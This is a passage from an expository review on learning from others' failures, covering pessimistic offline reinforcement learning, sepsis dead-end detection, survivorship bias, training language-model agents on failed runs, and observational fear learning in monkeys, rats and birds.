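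Relying on recorded runs can distort an action's value when those runs contain mistakes. If a robot in the log entered a harmless corridor and then recklessly drove down stairs at the far end, a large λ counts much of the fall against entering the corridor, even though the new policy might have stopped in time. A smaller λ reduces this effect but relies more on the network's guesses.

Kim and Oh say their method also helps when an agent trained offline goes on to train online. Pessimism is useful during offline training, because the agent can't check its estimates, but during online training it can stop the agent from checking them. In the table, a robot with β = 5 takes the wide detour. If it keeps this penalty and always takes the action with the highest value, it will gather more data about the detour and none about the alternatives, so it will never discover that passing slowly is slightly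 better. This resembles the hot stove effect, except that the robot doesn't need a bad experience to start avoiding an option.

Removing the penalty brings back the original problem. The robot would immediately switch to full speed past the stairs, the action with the highest recorded average and the least evidence. At a risk of 1 in 100 per trip, it would make about 100 trips on average before its first fall. That fall would lower its average for full speed from 9.90 to about 0.2, which is close to the correct value, but the correction would come too late to prevent the fall.

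## Records that contain disasters and records that leave them out

A robot that trains on its fleet's shared log can learn from falls that destroyed other robots. Its own history can contain at most one fatal event, and it can't learn from that one. A pooled record can contain many, provided somebody keeps the histories of the agents that died.

The fatal version of option B kills the agent on 1 trial in 1,000. If 100 agents each plan to try it 500 times, about 39 die before finishing, and together the agents complete about 39,400 trials. Dividing deaths by trials gives the right risk, and with 39 deaths the estimate will usually fall between 0.7 and 1.4 in 1,000. The chance that all 100 survive is about 2 in 10²². If the agents act at the same time and report every death at once, the first report arrives after about ten rounds on average, and the other 99 can stop then.

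Now suppose that when an agent dies, its log is lost. The 61 remaining logs contain about 30,300 trials and no deaths, which is just enough for a learner to conclude with 95% confidence that the risk is below 1 in 10,000. More agents would make the learner more confident of this. Pessimism about unfamiliar actions could lead the learner to avoid B if every entry for it were deleted, but it doesn't help when only the fatal entries are missing, because B is still one of the best-documented actions in the record.

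### Medical dead-ends

Hospitals keep the records of patients who die. In *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021) used such records to learn which treatments to avoid. They argue that a fixed record rarely covers enough alternatives to show which treatment is best, but may still show that a particular treatment tends to end badly.

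They define a dead-end as a state from which death is certain, whatever treatment follows. A patient may spend hours or days in a dead-end while doctors keep treating them, so the decision that mattered may come long before the death. Similarly, a robot that has tipped over the top stair is in a dead-end before it hits the landing.

To find these states, they train a value function on deaths alone. The reward is −1 when a patient dies and 0 at every other step, including recovery. There is no discounting, so a late death counts as much as an early one. If Q_D(s, a) is the best achievable value after treatment a in state s, they prove that, for every state and treatment,

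−Q_D = P_D + F_D + M_D

P_D is the probability that the treatment leads straight into a dead-end, and F_D is the probability that the patient dies immediately. M_D is the probability that the patient avoids both but dies later despite the best possible care. The sum of these three probabilities is therefore the lowest risk of death still achievable after the treatment. A state is a dead-end exactly when this risk is 1 for every treatment. As a check, a second function, Q_R, is trained with a reward of +1 for recovery and 0 otherwise.

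The estimated risk then limits how often a policy π may choose the treatment:

π(s, a) ≤ 1 + Q_D(s, a)

If the lowest achievable risk of death after a treatment is 80%, the policy may choose that treatment at most 20% of the time. Nobody can observe P_D and F_D directly, but their sum can't exceed −Q_D, so the cap is always strict enough to account for both.

This cap barely reduces rare harm. If an agent can switch to the safe option A after surviving a trial of B, the lowest achievable risk after choosing B is 0.001. The rule then lets the agent choose B on 99.9% of trials, and nearly all the deaths still happen. In a dead-end, every cap is zero, so no policy can satisfy the rule. The rule is most useful between these extremes, where some treatments are very likely to be fatal and others are not.

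Fatemi and colleagues applied the method to 19,611 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, of whom 1,881 died. For each four-hour period, the records gave 44 measurements and one of 25 treatments. The treatments combined five levels of intravenous fluid with five levels of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Deaths were scarce, so the researchers filled 2 of the 64 places in each training batch with the final steps of patients who died. This oversampling probably raises the estimated risks, while the usual overestimation of values lowers them, so the outputs are better read as scores than as probabilities.

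The method red-flagged a patient when the median estimate across the 25 treatments fell below −0.25 for Q_D and 0.75 for Q_R. Among the test patients, 32.6% of those who died remained red-flagged for more than eight hours, compared with 0.5% of survivors. Twenty-four hours before death, the method identified more than 12% of the treatments given to dying patients as harmful, with a false-positive rate of 0.6%.

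It also flagged 2.7% of the patients who died as having entered a dead-end up to 48 hours before death, with a false-positive rate of 0.2%. The test group contained 282 patients who died and 2,660 who survived. If those rates apply to the whole group, the early flags covered about eight patients who died and five who survived. Nobody survives a true dead-end, so the flags on survivors were wrong, and Fatemi and colleagues warn against assuming that a red-flagged patient has reached one.

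Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi (2023), in *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found the original method too optimistic because it judges a treatment by its average outcome. They estimate the full distribution of outcomes and average only the worst fraction, α. If death counts as −1 and survival as 0, a treatment that kills 3% of patients scores −0.3 with α = 0.1 instead of −0.03, because all the deaths fall in the worst tenth. This setting gives rare deaths up to ten times as much weight, but designers have to choose α themselves.

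On 6,188 patients from a newer database, this version raised flags about 10 hours earlier on average. Its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random patient who died above a random survivor, was 0.79, compared with 0.66 for the original. Adding only the conservative Q-learning penalty to the original raised its AUC to 0.77. The earlier flags also appeared for patients who survived, so doctors would get some false alarms.

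### Why the sickest patients make treatment look dangerous

Predicting death is easier than showing that a treatment caused it. Suppose a drug cuts the risk of death by a fifth, from 50% to 40% in severe cases and from 10% to 8% in mild ones. Doctors give it to 800 of 1,000 severe patients and 200 of 1,000 mild ones. Of the 1,000 treated patients, 336 die, compared with 180 of the 1,000 untreated. If the record omits severity, the drug seems to nearly double the risk, and the rule allows treatment at most 66% of the time and no treatment up to 82% of the time. Recording a hundred times as many patients in the same way would make the estimates more precise without correcting the error.

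Fatemi and colleagues' 44 measurements capture much of this severity. Fatemi and colleagues also compared 74 patients who died with 77 who survived, starting 24 hours before each patient's first flag. Until that flag, the two groups had similar estimated risk and similar scores on a standard severity scale, and the estimates suggested that better treatments had been available. They conclude that the groups did not differ inherently. But choosing patients by when their estimates first cross a threshold tends to make those estimates look alike, and the patients may have differed in unrecorded ways. Killian and colleagues make no causal claims about individual treatments.

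In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) saw a related error when they trained a standard algorithm on sepsis records. The algorithm tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all of these patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the algorithm rated minimal treatment higher, even though doctors had hardly ever tried it on them.

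A penalty for rare actions can prevent that mistake. But *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning* acknowledges that conservative Q-learning can't remove the bias from how doctors select patients for treatment. If an unrecorded factor affects both the treatment and the outcome, the data may not determine a policy's value. *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2020) therefore calculates upper and lower bounds on the value, which depend on the assumed strength of the hidden factor.

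Doctors also withdraw treatment from dying patients to keep them comfortable, and the record may not give the reason. Fatemi and colleagues' definition of death includes cases in which staff disconnected life support. In *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*, Ren and Liao (2026) tested whether models learn the wrong lesson from such withdrawals. They artificially raised patients' lactate values, a sign of worsening shock that calls for more support under clinical guidelines. One model, trained to imitate doctors and given their earlier doses as input, had matched the recorded doses far more closely than a second model. But at moderate to high lactate levels it cut treatment by about 15%, while the second model increased treatment by about 10%. The second model could not see earlier doses, gave less weight to common treatment patterns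 and used conservative Q-learning, so the test doesn't show which of these changes helped.

Such doubts still affect prominent results. *ABC'S of AI* (Murray, Bauer and colleagues, 2026) examines the OVISS study by Kalimouttou and colleagues, which used reinforcement learning on more than 14,000 patients to decide when to start the drug vasopressin. OVISS projected that following the model would lower the odds of death by 19%. Murray and colleagues point out that the data omitted antibiotics and whether doctors had controlled the source of the infection. A hidden factor associated with both vasopressin and the outcome by 46% each could explain the whole benefit. Randomised trials of such drugs found a 5% lower risk of death, with an interval that includes no effect.

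### When the failures have vanished

Medical records can omit deaths too, if they stop when patients leave hospital. Romero-Hernández and Camara (2026), in *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care*, used records of 47,144 intensive-care stays to train two dosing policies, one to reduce only pain and the other to reduce both pain and deaths within 30 days of discharge. Mortality was slightly higher when doctors' dosing was closer to the pain-only policy (a correlation of 0.12), and lower when it was closer to the other policy (−0.32). The two policies differed most clearly for patients with several other illnesses. The correlations come from old records, so confounding could affect them as well.

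Records of companies often leave out the ones that failed. Denrell argues in *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (2003) that managers learn from a biased sample, because they can observe only the companies that survived and because books and the business press concentrate on successful ones. A risky practice unrelated to performance across all companies can then appear to improve it.

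The practice can even be harmful. Suppose 1,000 delivery companies insure their robots and 1,000 don't. An insured company earns 5 points every year. Each year, one in five uninsured companies has an accident, loses 20 points and closes, while the others earn 8 points. In the first year, the uninsured companies average 2.4 points, less than half of what the insured ones earn.

After five years, about 328 uninsured companies remain, and each has earned 8 points every year. Anyone who studies only the surviving companies will find that going without insurance adds 3 points a year. The survivors' accounts contain no accidents, so a learner who copies the survivors gives accidents no weight. The number of survivors is a clue to the accidents, but only for someone who knows that 1,000 uninsured companies started out.

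Success stories distort the picture further because writers choose them from among the survivors. *Success stories cause false beliefs about success* explains that a few selected successes can make a feature seem helpful even if it is associated with failure in a more representative sample. The way people describe decisions adds to the distortion. In an account by the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2004), Denrell says people tend to call a decision visionary if it turned out well and reckless if it didn't, even when the behaviour was essentially the same.

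People don't seem to correct for missing failures on their own. According to a blog summary, *The Failure Gap* (2026) compared actual failure rates with those reflected in 2.4 million news articles, social media and online reviews, and found that failures were underrepresented in every domain studied. After people read glowing reviews of the painkiller Advil, their estimate of how often it doesn't work fell from 30% to 7%, though the actual figure was 52%.

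### Training language-model agents on failed attempts

Developers of language-model agents often discard failures deliberately. In rejection sampling, a model attempts a task several times, a program checks the results, and the developers train on the successful runs. This is reasonable because supervised training teaches a model to imitate every recorded response, including unmarked mistakes (*From Patches to Trajectories*, 2026). But the survey *Terminal Agents* (2026) notes that discarding failures can also remove the misdiagnoses, rollbacks and repairs that could teach an agent how to recover.

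Failed runs can be useful for training even without any label. In *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?*, Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026) trained models to work at a computer's command line by imitating 2,500 failed runs of DeepSeek-V3.2. A 32-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 16.1% of the test tasks, compared with 20.6% when trained on 8,100 successful DeepSeek runs and 15.4% when trained on 8,100 successful runs by Claude Opus 4.6, a stronger agent. They attribute the usefulness of DeepSeek's runs to its tendency to inspect files before changing them, which a model can also learn from failed runs. A smaller, 8-billion-parameter model solved only 3.5% after training on the failed runs, compared with 10.5% after training on DeepSeek's successful ones.

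Some developers therefore select runs by how the agent behaved. In *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026), a model trained on runs filtered by behaviour scored 30.66 overall, while one trained on runs filtered only by outcome scored 26.13, although the outcome filter improved results in one more of the 12 settings. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) keeps failed runs that show sound diagnosis and recovery, and drops successful ones that relied on leaked answers.

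Other researchers use failures to produce better training examples. In *FailForge*, Lv, E and colleagues (2026) started with 2,401 programming tasks. A teacher model failed 832 of them five times in a row. An agent compared each set of failed runs with the correct solution and wrote a general lesson, such as checking every place that uses a changed name. A second model screened out lessons that gave away the answer. Given the remaining lessons, the teacher solved over 26% of the failed tasks. Lv and colleagues added these successes to a small model's training data, leaving out the lessons and the failed runs. The small model's success rate on a standard programming test rose from 59.6% to 66.2%. Giving the teacher five more attempts without lessons raised the small model's rate only to 63.0%.

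*Motif 3* (2026) finds the decisions that tend to cause trouble in failed runs and trains on corrected versions of them. *PALADIN* (2025) inserts tool failures into existing runs and has a stronger model write the recovery, which yielded more than 50,000 examples. *AgentHER* (2026) keeps the failed run and changes its goal to something the agent did achieve, if two language models agree that the run now counts as a success. This could be dangerous after a harmful mistake, because a run that deleted the wrong folder could become a successful example of deleting that folder.

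Training data can also include failures labelled as failures. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes two earlier methods of this kind. NAT trains on failed runs marked as failed, and ETO pairs an agent's failures with successes so that training favours the successes. In *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model* (2026), the learner predicts what will follow an action, and one version predicts only success or failure. Its training data came from about 4,000 runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5. The predictor can learn from failed runs what a poor action leads to, without having to imitate the action.

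Labeled failures aren't always worth including. *Contextual Experience Replay for Self-Improvement of Language Agents* (2025) gives an agent lessons from earlier runs while it works, without retraining it. Lessons from successful runs alone worked somewhat better than lessons from both successful and failed runs, possibly because the failed runs contained misleading sequences of actions.

Most of these failures are unfinished tasks. The tests count completed tasks and don't measure how much an agent would give up to avoid deleting somebody's data. Safety training data can also leave out harm. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) trains agents to choose a safe next action, and discards any record in which earlier actions already caused the harm, since the next action can't prevent it. That makes sense for teaching prevention, but those records could have shown an agent what to do after an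 accident.

### When others' outcomes correct an agent's own sample

Other agents can help even if they know no more than the learner. Park and Puranam, in *Vicarious Learning Without Knowledge Differentials*, use computer simulations to show that learning from others can make up for known weaknesses of learning by doing. For example, a quarter of learners give up on option C, which pays 3 points half of the time and nothing otherwise, because their first two tries both pay nothing. If ten learners pool their first two tries, the chance that the average falls below the 1 point that A pays is about 6%. But they have to report the zeros too, because C will seem to pay 3 points every time if they share only their wins.

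A record that includes some deaths can still understate a fatal risk if most deaths are missing. If nine in ten of the dead agents' logs disappear, the learner would estimate B's risk from the pooled record at about 1 in 8,000 instead of 1 in 1,000. A list of all 100 agents that set out would show that about 35 logs were missing. Without the list, the learner can't distinguish a safe option from one whose deaths all went unrecorded.

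The record also has to include the reasons for the agents' choices, unless those choices were made at random. If operators send only their oldest robots past the stairs, the falls may be due more to worn brakes than to the route. Assigning routes randomly would remove this bias, but it would also send some robots past the stairs just to find out how many fall.

Even a complete and unbiased record describes only the agents that made it. Fatemi and colleagues did not test their method on patients from another hospital, where doctors may treat sepsis differently. A risk estimate based on a fleet's falls can be precise for that fleet but wrong for a new model with a higher centre of gravity.

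## How animals learn about danger from others

Animals keep no records, so an animal can learn from another's misfortune only through what it sees, hears or smells for itself, and it seldom perceives everything that happened. It may notice only that a companion avoids something or is frightened. Less often, it sees the companion get hurt or comes across the body.

An observer learns less from another animal's avoidance than from its fear or injury. A monkey that leaves pink corn alone may fear it, dislike it or be full. Fear is more informative because it varies in strength, but its strength reflects only how dangerous the frightened animal believes the thing to be. An injury shows the harm itself. Heyes (1994), in *Social Learning in Animals*, describes rats that avoided a candle after watching another rat sniff the flame and burn itself.

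Death is the most serious harm an animal can learn about from others, but the observer may find only a body and have to guess at the cause. In *Wild American crows gather around their dead to learn about danger* (2015), Swift and Marzluff had masked people stand with a dead crow near places where wild crows fed. The crows scolded them and weeks later still scolded people in the same masks, though none of these people had killed a crow.

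### Distress in place of a shock

Most explanations start from classical conditioning, in which an animal comes to fear a harmless cue, such as a tone, after experiencing it together with something unpleasant, such as a shock. In observational conditioning, another animal's distress takes the place of the shock. For example, a monkey sees a snake and, at the same time, a companion clutching the bars of its cage in fear. The companion's fear upsets the monkey, and later the snake upsets it even when the companion is gone.

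In 1993, Mineka and Cook published experiments that separated observers' distress at another monkey's fear from their distress at a snake. Every observer was upset when it first watched a frightened monkey, but only those that could also see the snake stayed upset in later sessions. Another monkey's fear seems to lose its effect quickly if observers can't see the cause. By the later sessions, the observers that could see the snake were probably reacting to the snake itself, since a single session was enough to teach a significant fear of snakes.

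Cook and Mineka (1989), in *Observational Conditioning of Fear to Fear-Relevant Versus Fear-Irrelevant Stimuli in Rhesus Monkeys*, report from earlier work that observers acquired more fear when the demonstrator's fear was more intense. A robot that copies an operator's steering gets no information about how afraid the operator is.

Heyes points out two gaps in this account. An observer's distress might result from learning that the snake is dangerous, rather than being necessary for that learning. Giving observers an anxiety-reducing drug before they watch would help settle this. It is also unclear whether monkeys are born reacting to other monkeys' fear or learn to do so because predators have often appeared after their companions showed fear.

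A rat's own experience of shocks affects how it responds to another rat's pain. Church (1959), in *Emotional Reactions of Rats to the Pain of Others*, trained rats to press a lever for food and found that they pressed less when a neighbouring rat was shocked. The effect was largest in rats that had earlier received shocks at the same moments as a neighbour, and weakest in rats that had never received any. If this holds more widely, an animal may have to suffer some harm itself before it takes much notice of harm to others. Even then, it may not learn what to avoid. Nicolle, Symmonds and Dolan (2011), in *Optimistic biases in observational learning of value*, cite a finding that rats watched lights signal shocks to another rat but did not use those signals in their own choices.

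Mice that watch another mouse receive shocks learn where the shocks happened. In *Observational fear learning involves affective pain system and Cav1.2 Ca2+ channels in ACC* (2010), Jeon, Kim and colleagues let mice watch through a transparent partition while another mouse received repeated foot shocks. The observers froze as they watched and again when they returned to the chamber the next day, although they had never felt a shock there. They froze more if the other mouse was a sibling or a long-term mate.

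Jeon and colleagues then temporarily silenced the anterior cingulate cortex, which contributes to the unpleasantness of pain. This substantially impaired the learning. Silencing the parts of the thalamus that relay the location and type of pain had no effect. These results support the conditioning account, since learning from another mouse's pain seems to depend on some of the same circuits as being in pain. But a mouse loses nothing by freezing in an empty chamber, so the experiment doesn't show how much food or comfort the mouse would give up to avoid the chamber.

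### Frightened monkeys on film

Monkeys raised in the wild are usually afraid of snakes, unlike those raised in laboratories. In a 1980 experiment by Mineka, Keir and Price (abstract in PsychTable's *Wariness Around Snakes*), ten wild-reared and ten laboratory-reared rhesus monkeys had to reach past a snake for food. Most of the wild-reared monkeys showed considerable fear of real, toy and model snakes, while most of the laboratory-reared monkeys reacted only mildly.

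The wild-reared monkeys had presumably learned this fear, but few could have learned it by surviving a cobra's bite. They more plausibly learned it by watching other monkeys. When laboratory-reared monkeys spent several sessions watching a wild-reared monkey panic near snakes, most quickly became intensely afraid of snakes, and they were still afraid three months later.

Cook and Mineka wanted to know whether a monkey could learn to fear anything in this way. To compare snakes with flowers fairly, they needed demonstrators that were equally terrified of both, but monkeys don't fear flowers. So they filmed two monkeys reacting to a live snake and a very large toy one, then edited the films so that the monkeys seemed to show the same panic at a smaller toy snake in one version and at silk flowers in the other.

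Twenty-two laboratory-reared monkeys watched one version or the other in 12 sessions over three to four weeks. Each film contained six one-minute scenes of panic and 14 short scenes in which the demonstrator calmly reached over a wooden block for food. Before and after the sessions, each observer had to reach over the actual toy snakes or flowers for a treat. The experimenters timed the reach, up to 60 seconds, and counted 12 signs of disturbance, such as grimacing and retreating to the back of the cage.

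Before the films, both groups reached for the treat quickly. Afterwards, the monkeys that had watched the snake version took significantly longer to reach over toy snakes than over blocks, and showed more disturbance. Those that had watched the flower version reached over the flowers as readily as before.

In a second experiment, 20 more monkeys watched films of both a toy crocodile and a toy rabbit. One group saw demonstrators panic at the crocodile and stay calm near the rabbit, and it learned to fear the crocodile. The other group saw the reverse and learned to fear neither toy. Both groups saw the same amount of panic and the same amount of the crocodile, so the films probably did not just make the monkeys nervous enough to fear any reptile. However, in an earlier experiment of the same design, 2 of the 13 monkeys that saw panic at flowers and calm near snakes showed signs of fearing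 snakes.

One of the two demonstrator monkeys had grown up in a laboratory and had learned to fear snakes by watching another monkey in an earlier experiment. It then passed the fear on to monkeys that saw it only on a screen. Fear can therefore spread far from the original danger, even if no animal checks whether the danger is still there.

The treats a monkey refuses measure how much weight it gives to snakes. Cook and Mineka showed that watching others made monkeys give up food to avoid snakes. They could not tell how much food a monkey would give up to avoid a given risk of a bite, because each trial offered one treat for at most a minute and the toy snake could not hurt anyone.

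### A calm companion

Watching can also teach an animal that something is safe. In a 1986 experiment that Heyes describes, three groups of monkeys had different experiences before they watched another monkey panic near snakes. The first group had watched a calm monkey reach over snakes for food, the second had reached over snakes for food themselves, and the third had watched a calm monkey reach over wooden blocks.

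The third group became the most afraid of snakes. Some evidence suggested that the first group ended up less afraid than the second, so watching a calm companion may have protected monkeys better than handling the situation themselves. *How observing others influences the subsequent acquisition of fear of bodily sensations* (Albert, Benke and Melzig, 2026) summarises the result as less fear, or even none, in monkeys that had watched a calm companion.

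Psychologists call this immunisation. It resembles latent inhibition, in which animals are slower to learn that something is dangerous if they have often met it without consequence. *Inhibition of Vicariously Learned Fear in Children Using Positive Modeling* gives the example that children who have met many friendly dogs are less likely to become afraid after one bad encounter. Heyes doubts that immunisation needs a special social explanation. The monkeys in the second group had learned to associate snakes with food as well as learning that snakes were harmless. In rats, learning to associate a tone with food weakens the protection that earlier exposure to the tone gives against later fear of it.

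Immunisation could be a problem when harm is rare. Suppose a kind of snake strikes one monkey in every 500 that reach past it. A young monkey that watches 20 others reach past has a 96% chance of seeing no strike. By the time it sees a companion panic, it has already watched 20 others stay calm. Like a learner whose records leave out disasters, it has seen only safe outcomes, but in its case the disaster just hasn't happened yet. In the 1986 experiment, all the calm sessions came first, so its results don't show what monkeys would learn from a natural mixture of calm and panic. Calm companions are also usually right, and a monkey that took fright whenever a neighbour did would often miss chances to eat.

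### Traces of ancestors' deaths

In 1971, the psychologist Martin Seligman proposed that natural selection has prepared people to learn some fears quickly, because ancestors who were slow to fear snakes or heights were more likely to die before having children. An animal with this readiness still has to learn the fear. The laboratory monkeys hardly reacted to snakes until they saw another monkey panic, and then they quickly learned to be afraid.

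Selection can respond to a risk that no individual could measure. Suppose 1 in 100 monkeys without the readiness die from snake attacks before they breed, while no monkeys with it do. The other 99% of unready monkeys survive this danger and have no reason to think they lack anything. But if offspring inherit the trait from one parent, the ratio of unready to ready monkeys falls by 1% each generation, so it halves in about 69 generations and falls to about 1/23,000 of its original value after 1,000.

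This process is free of the bias that affects a learner who hears only from survivors, because animals killed before they breed don't pass on their traits. It is also very slow, and it prepares animals for past dangers. Monkeys could have evolved a readiness to fear snakes in this way, but not power lines. If their descendants moved to a country without dangerous snakes, they would keep the readiness for a long time without benefiting from it.

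Cook and Mineka's films are good evidence for such a readiness because their observers had never encountered snakes, crocodiles, flowers or rabbits, so earlier experience couldn't explain the difference. The toys didn't move, and the flowers were more conspicuous to humans than the snakes were.

Cook and Mineka tested whether monkeys just find flowers hard to learn about. They had 13 monkeys choose between pictures on a screen for food, with snakes in some pairs and flowers in others. Only six monkeys solved all the problems, but those six solved the flower problems at least as fast as the snake problems, which suggests that the difficulty with flowers is specific to fear. Heyes isn't convinced, because the pictures differed from those in the fear experiments. The monkeys also had to tell the snakes from a red square but the flowers from a blue diamond, which may have made the flower problems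 easier.

Davey (1995), in *Preparedness and phobias*, raises a different objection, that the demonstrators on film were really reacting to a snake. If rhesus monkeys have a distinct fear response to snakes, the observers may have found it out of place next to flowers. Vervet monkeys do respond differently to different predators. Defenders of the experiments reply that nobody has found predator-specific responses in rhesus monkeys, and that if such responses had evolved, they would be an inherited preparation for danger.

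Cook and Mineka admit that the evolutionary explanation also has gaps. Poisonous snakes are common in India, where rhesus monkeys evolved, but there is hardly any direct evidence that crocodiles hunted the monkeys' ancestors. The monkeys may fear crocodiles only because crocodiles look somewhat like snakes. It's also unclear which features matter for the fear, since a rubber toy isn't slimy, fast or unpredictable. Cook and Mineka suggest testing monkeys with turtles, which are reptiles but no threat to them, and testing primates that evolved where no snakes hunted them.

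Blackbirds can learn from each other to treat harmless things as enemies. In *Cultural transmission of enemy recognition* (1978), Curio, Ernst and Vieth made blackbirds think that another blackbird was mobbing a harmless Australian bird. The observers then mobbed the Australian bird too. They also learned to mob a plastic bottle, though less strongly. So an animal that is predisposed to fear some things can still learn to fear others, and the monkeys' failure to learn to fear flowers may not be typical.

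### Bitter almonds and sick rats

Many animals can learn from others which foods are dangerous. In *Social transmission of avoidance among predators facilitates the spread of novel prey*, Thorogood, Kokko and Mappes (2018) showed great tits a film of another great tit opening a marked paper packet that contained a bitter piece of almond. The bird on film shook its head and wiped its beak. When the observers later searched for food, they took fewer of the marked, bitter packets than birds that had not seen this film.

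Learning from others helps to explain how brightly coloured, bad-tasting prey can survive. When such prey first appear, no predator knows to avoid them, and a small population might die out if every bird had to taste one to learn. If several birds learn from one bird's disgust, fewer prey die for each bird that learns.

Rats do much worse with similar evidence. Heyes reports that a rat that smells a food on another rat's breath later eats more of that food. In *A failure to find socially mediated taste aversion learning in Norway rats* (1983), Galef, Wigmore and Kennett made the other rat sick after it had eaten. The observers still came to prefer the food, just as they did when the other rat was healthy.

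Lavin, Freise and Coombes (1980), in *Transferred flavor aversions in adult rats*, found that rats that tried a new flavour and then spent time with a sick rat avoided that flavour afterwards. A rat seems to treat a companion's sickness as a consequence of what it ate itself, but not of what the companion ate.

The failure may occur because, in nature, a rat that smells of food has usually eaten it and survived. Rats that eat a deadly poison tend not to come back, so their companions rarely smell the poison on a sick rat's breath, and there has been little selection for the ability to learn from it. Rats also nibble cautiously at new foods and learn well from their own stomach aches, which protects them against a poison that makes them ill but helps little against one that kills in small doses.

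### When animals copy

Copying becomes more attractive as finding out for oneself becomes more dangerous. Mobbs, Hagan and colleagues (2015), in *The ecology of human fear*, give a formula from the biologists Lima and Dill for the probability that a predator kills an animal:

P = 1 − exp(−αdT)

Here α is the rate at which the animal meets predators, d is the probability that it dies in a meeting, and T is the time it spends at risk. Suppose an animal meets a predator once every 20 hours on average, has a 10% chance of dying each time, and spends 100 hours at risk. It then has a 39% chance of being killed. If it halves the rate of meetings by noticing where others get chased, the chance falls to 22%. An animal that needed five meetings of its own to learn the same thing would have a 59% chance of surviving them.

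Copying has a cost too, because the others may be wrong. Rogers (1988), in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?*, analysed this trade-off, and a simplified version of his model shows how it works. Suppose the right behaviour is worth 1 point and changes in one generation out of ten. Individual learners always find it, but at a cost c, which includes the risk of dying in the attempt. Copiers pay nothing and do whatever a random member of the previous generation did. If a fraction q of the population copies, the probability that a copier is right settles at

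p = 0.9(1 − q) / (1 − 0.9q)

A copier is right 90% of the time when almost nobody else copies, and 82% of the time when half the population does. When nine in ten copy, this falls to 47%, because most copiers are copying other copiers and few animals notice when the world changes.

Copying does better than learning alone as long as p, the chance that a copier is right, is greater than 1 − c, where c is the number of points an animal loses by learning alone. If that loss is 0.3 points, copiers spread until they make up about 74% of the population and are right 70% of the time. If it is 0.5, they spread to about 89% and are right only half the time. So as learning alone becomes more dangerous, more animals copy and more of them are out of date. Once copiers stop spreading, they do no better than individual learners, so copying hasn't helped the population as a whole. An animal can do better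 if it copies only when the loss from learning alone would be large.

Minnows seem to copy others more when exploring would be risky. In *Social learning strategies and predation risk* (2008), Webster and Laland let minnows choose between two feeding patches, one of which other minnows had used, and varied the apparent danger from predators. The fish spent more time in the used patch when the danger was high than when it was low, even if their own earlier experience pointed to the other patch. This fits the idea that risk makes them copy more, although frightened minnows also seek company, which could have drawn some of them to that patch.

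Vervet monkeys can keep avoiding a food, and pass the habit on to their young, after the reason for avoiding it has gone. As Macmillan's *Learning by Observation* recounts, Erica van de Waal and colleagues gave groups of wild vervets blue and pink corn and made one colour taste disgusting. Four to six months later, when a new generation of infants had arrived, both colours tasted fine, but the adults still ate the colour they had learned to prefer. All but one of the 27 infants ate that colour too. The habit did the infants no harm because there was plenty of corn in the preferred colour, but it could have harmed them badly if the avoided colour had been the only food left in a bad season.

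### Which machine methods these animals resemble

The vervet infants come closest to behavioural cloning. They saw what the adults ate but never experienced the bad taste that had taught the adults to avoid the pink corn, so they could not tell whether it was deadly or merely unpleasant. Similarly, a robot policy cloned from a careful operator learns what the operator does, but not how harmful the avoided actions would be.

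Even animals that copy a particular movement usually pay attention to what it achieves. Budgerigars that saw another bird lift the lid of a food dish with its beak or feet tended to use the same body part. But Nicolle and colleagues note that budgerigars imitate less when the consequences of the observed behaviour aren't obvious, whereas an animal that was only cloning the behaviour would copy it regardless.

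Learning from recorded outcomes has closer parallels. Heyes describes monkeys that watched another monkey look for food under one of two objects. The observers tended to choose the same object if the demonstrator found food and the other object if it didn't. The rats that saw a companion burn itself on the candle also used an outcome, as do Kang and colleagues' penguins, which follow the first bird into the water only if no seal appears. These animals can learn from a clumsy or unlucky demonstrator, as a robot can when it studies its fleet's logs.

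An offline learner, however, receives a number for every outcome, and someone has decided in advance how bad a fall is. The rat by the candle has to work out for itself that a burn is bad, and Church's results suggest that it does this better if it has been in pain at the same time as another rat. A robot can also study thousands of trips, including those of other robots, whereas a rat might see only one burn in its life, so it can hardly estimate how often a candle burns a rat that sniffs it.

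The monkeys that learned to fear snakes don't fit either method well. They didn't have to copy the demonstrator's movements, and they never saw a snake bite anyone. They learned that snakes are dangerous and expressed this through their own reactions, which varied from one monkey to the next. This makes them more like the agent that learned fear from a "parent's" examples than like a clone.

The edited films also test for causal confusion. The flowers appeared whenever the demonstrators panicked, just as the dashboard light came on whenever the driver braked. Nothing in the flower film would lead a network trained from scratch to ignore the flowers. The monkeys did ignore them, which was correct, since the demonstrators had actually been reacting to a snake.

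The monkeys could not tell that the flowers were harmless and the panic was not genuine, so they would presumably have ignored poisonous flowers and real panic just as readily. An inherited readiness to learn some fears more easily than others protects an animal from some false lessons about danger, but it also makes the animal slow to learn certain true ones. Which effect matters more depends on how closely the animal's surroundings resemble those in which its ancestors evolved.

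## Observed, described and experienced losses in people and language models

A monkey can learn about a snake only by meeting it or by noticing how a companion reacts. People can also read what the odds are, and experimenters can pay them for choosing well. Researchers can therefore compare what people learn from suffering a loss, watching someone else suffer it and reading about it. They have recently begun giving language models similar tests.

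### Watching one's own choices

Nicolle and colleagues compared acting with watching by showing the same people the same outcomes twice. On the first day, 16 people repeatedly chose between two of four unfamiliar letters, which had fixed chances of winning of 80%, 60%, 40% and 20%. After every choice, they saw both letters' results, and a win for the chosen letter could earn them £1. On the second day, they watched a replay of their own choices, with the same wins and losses but four new letters, and believed the choices were another person's. On both days, they also regularly made test choices without seeing the results. The experimenters paid them for these too, so they had a reason to learn while watching as well.

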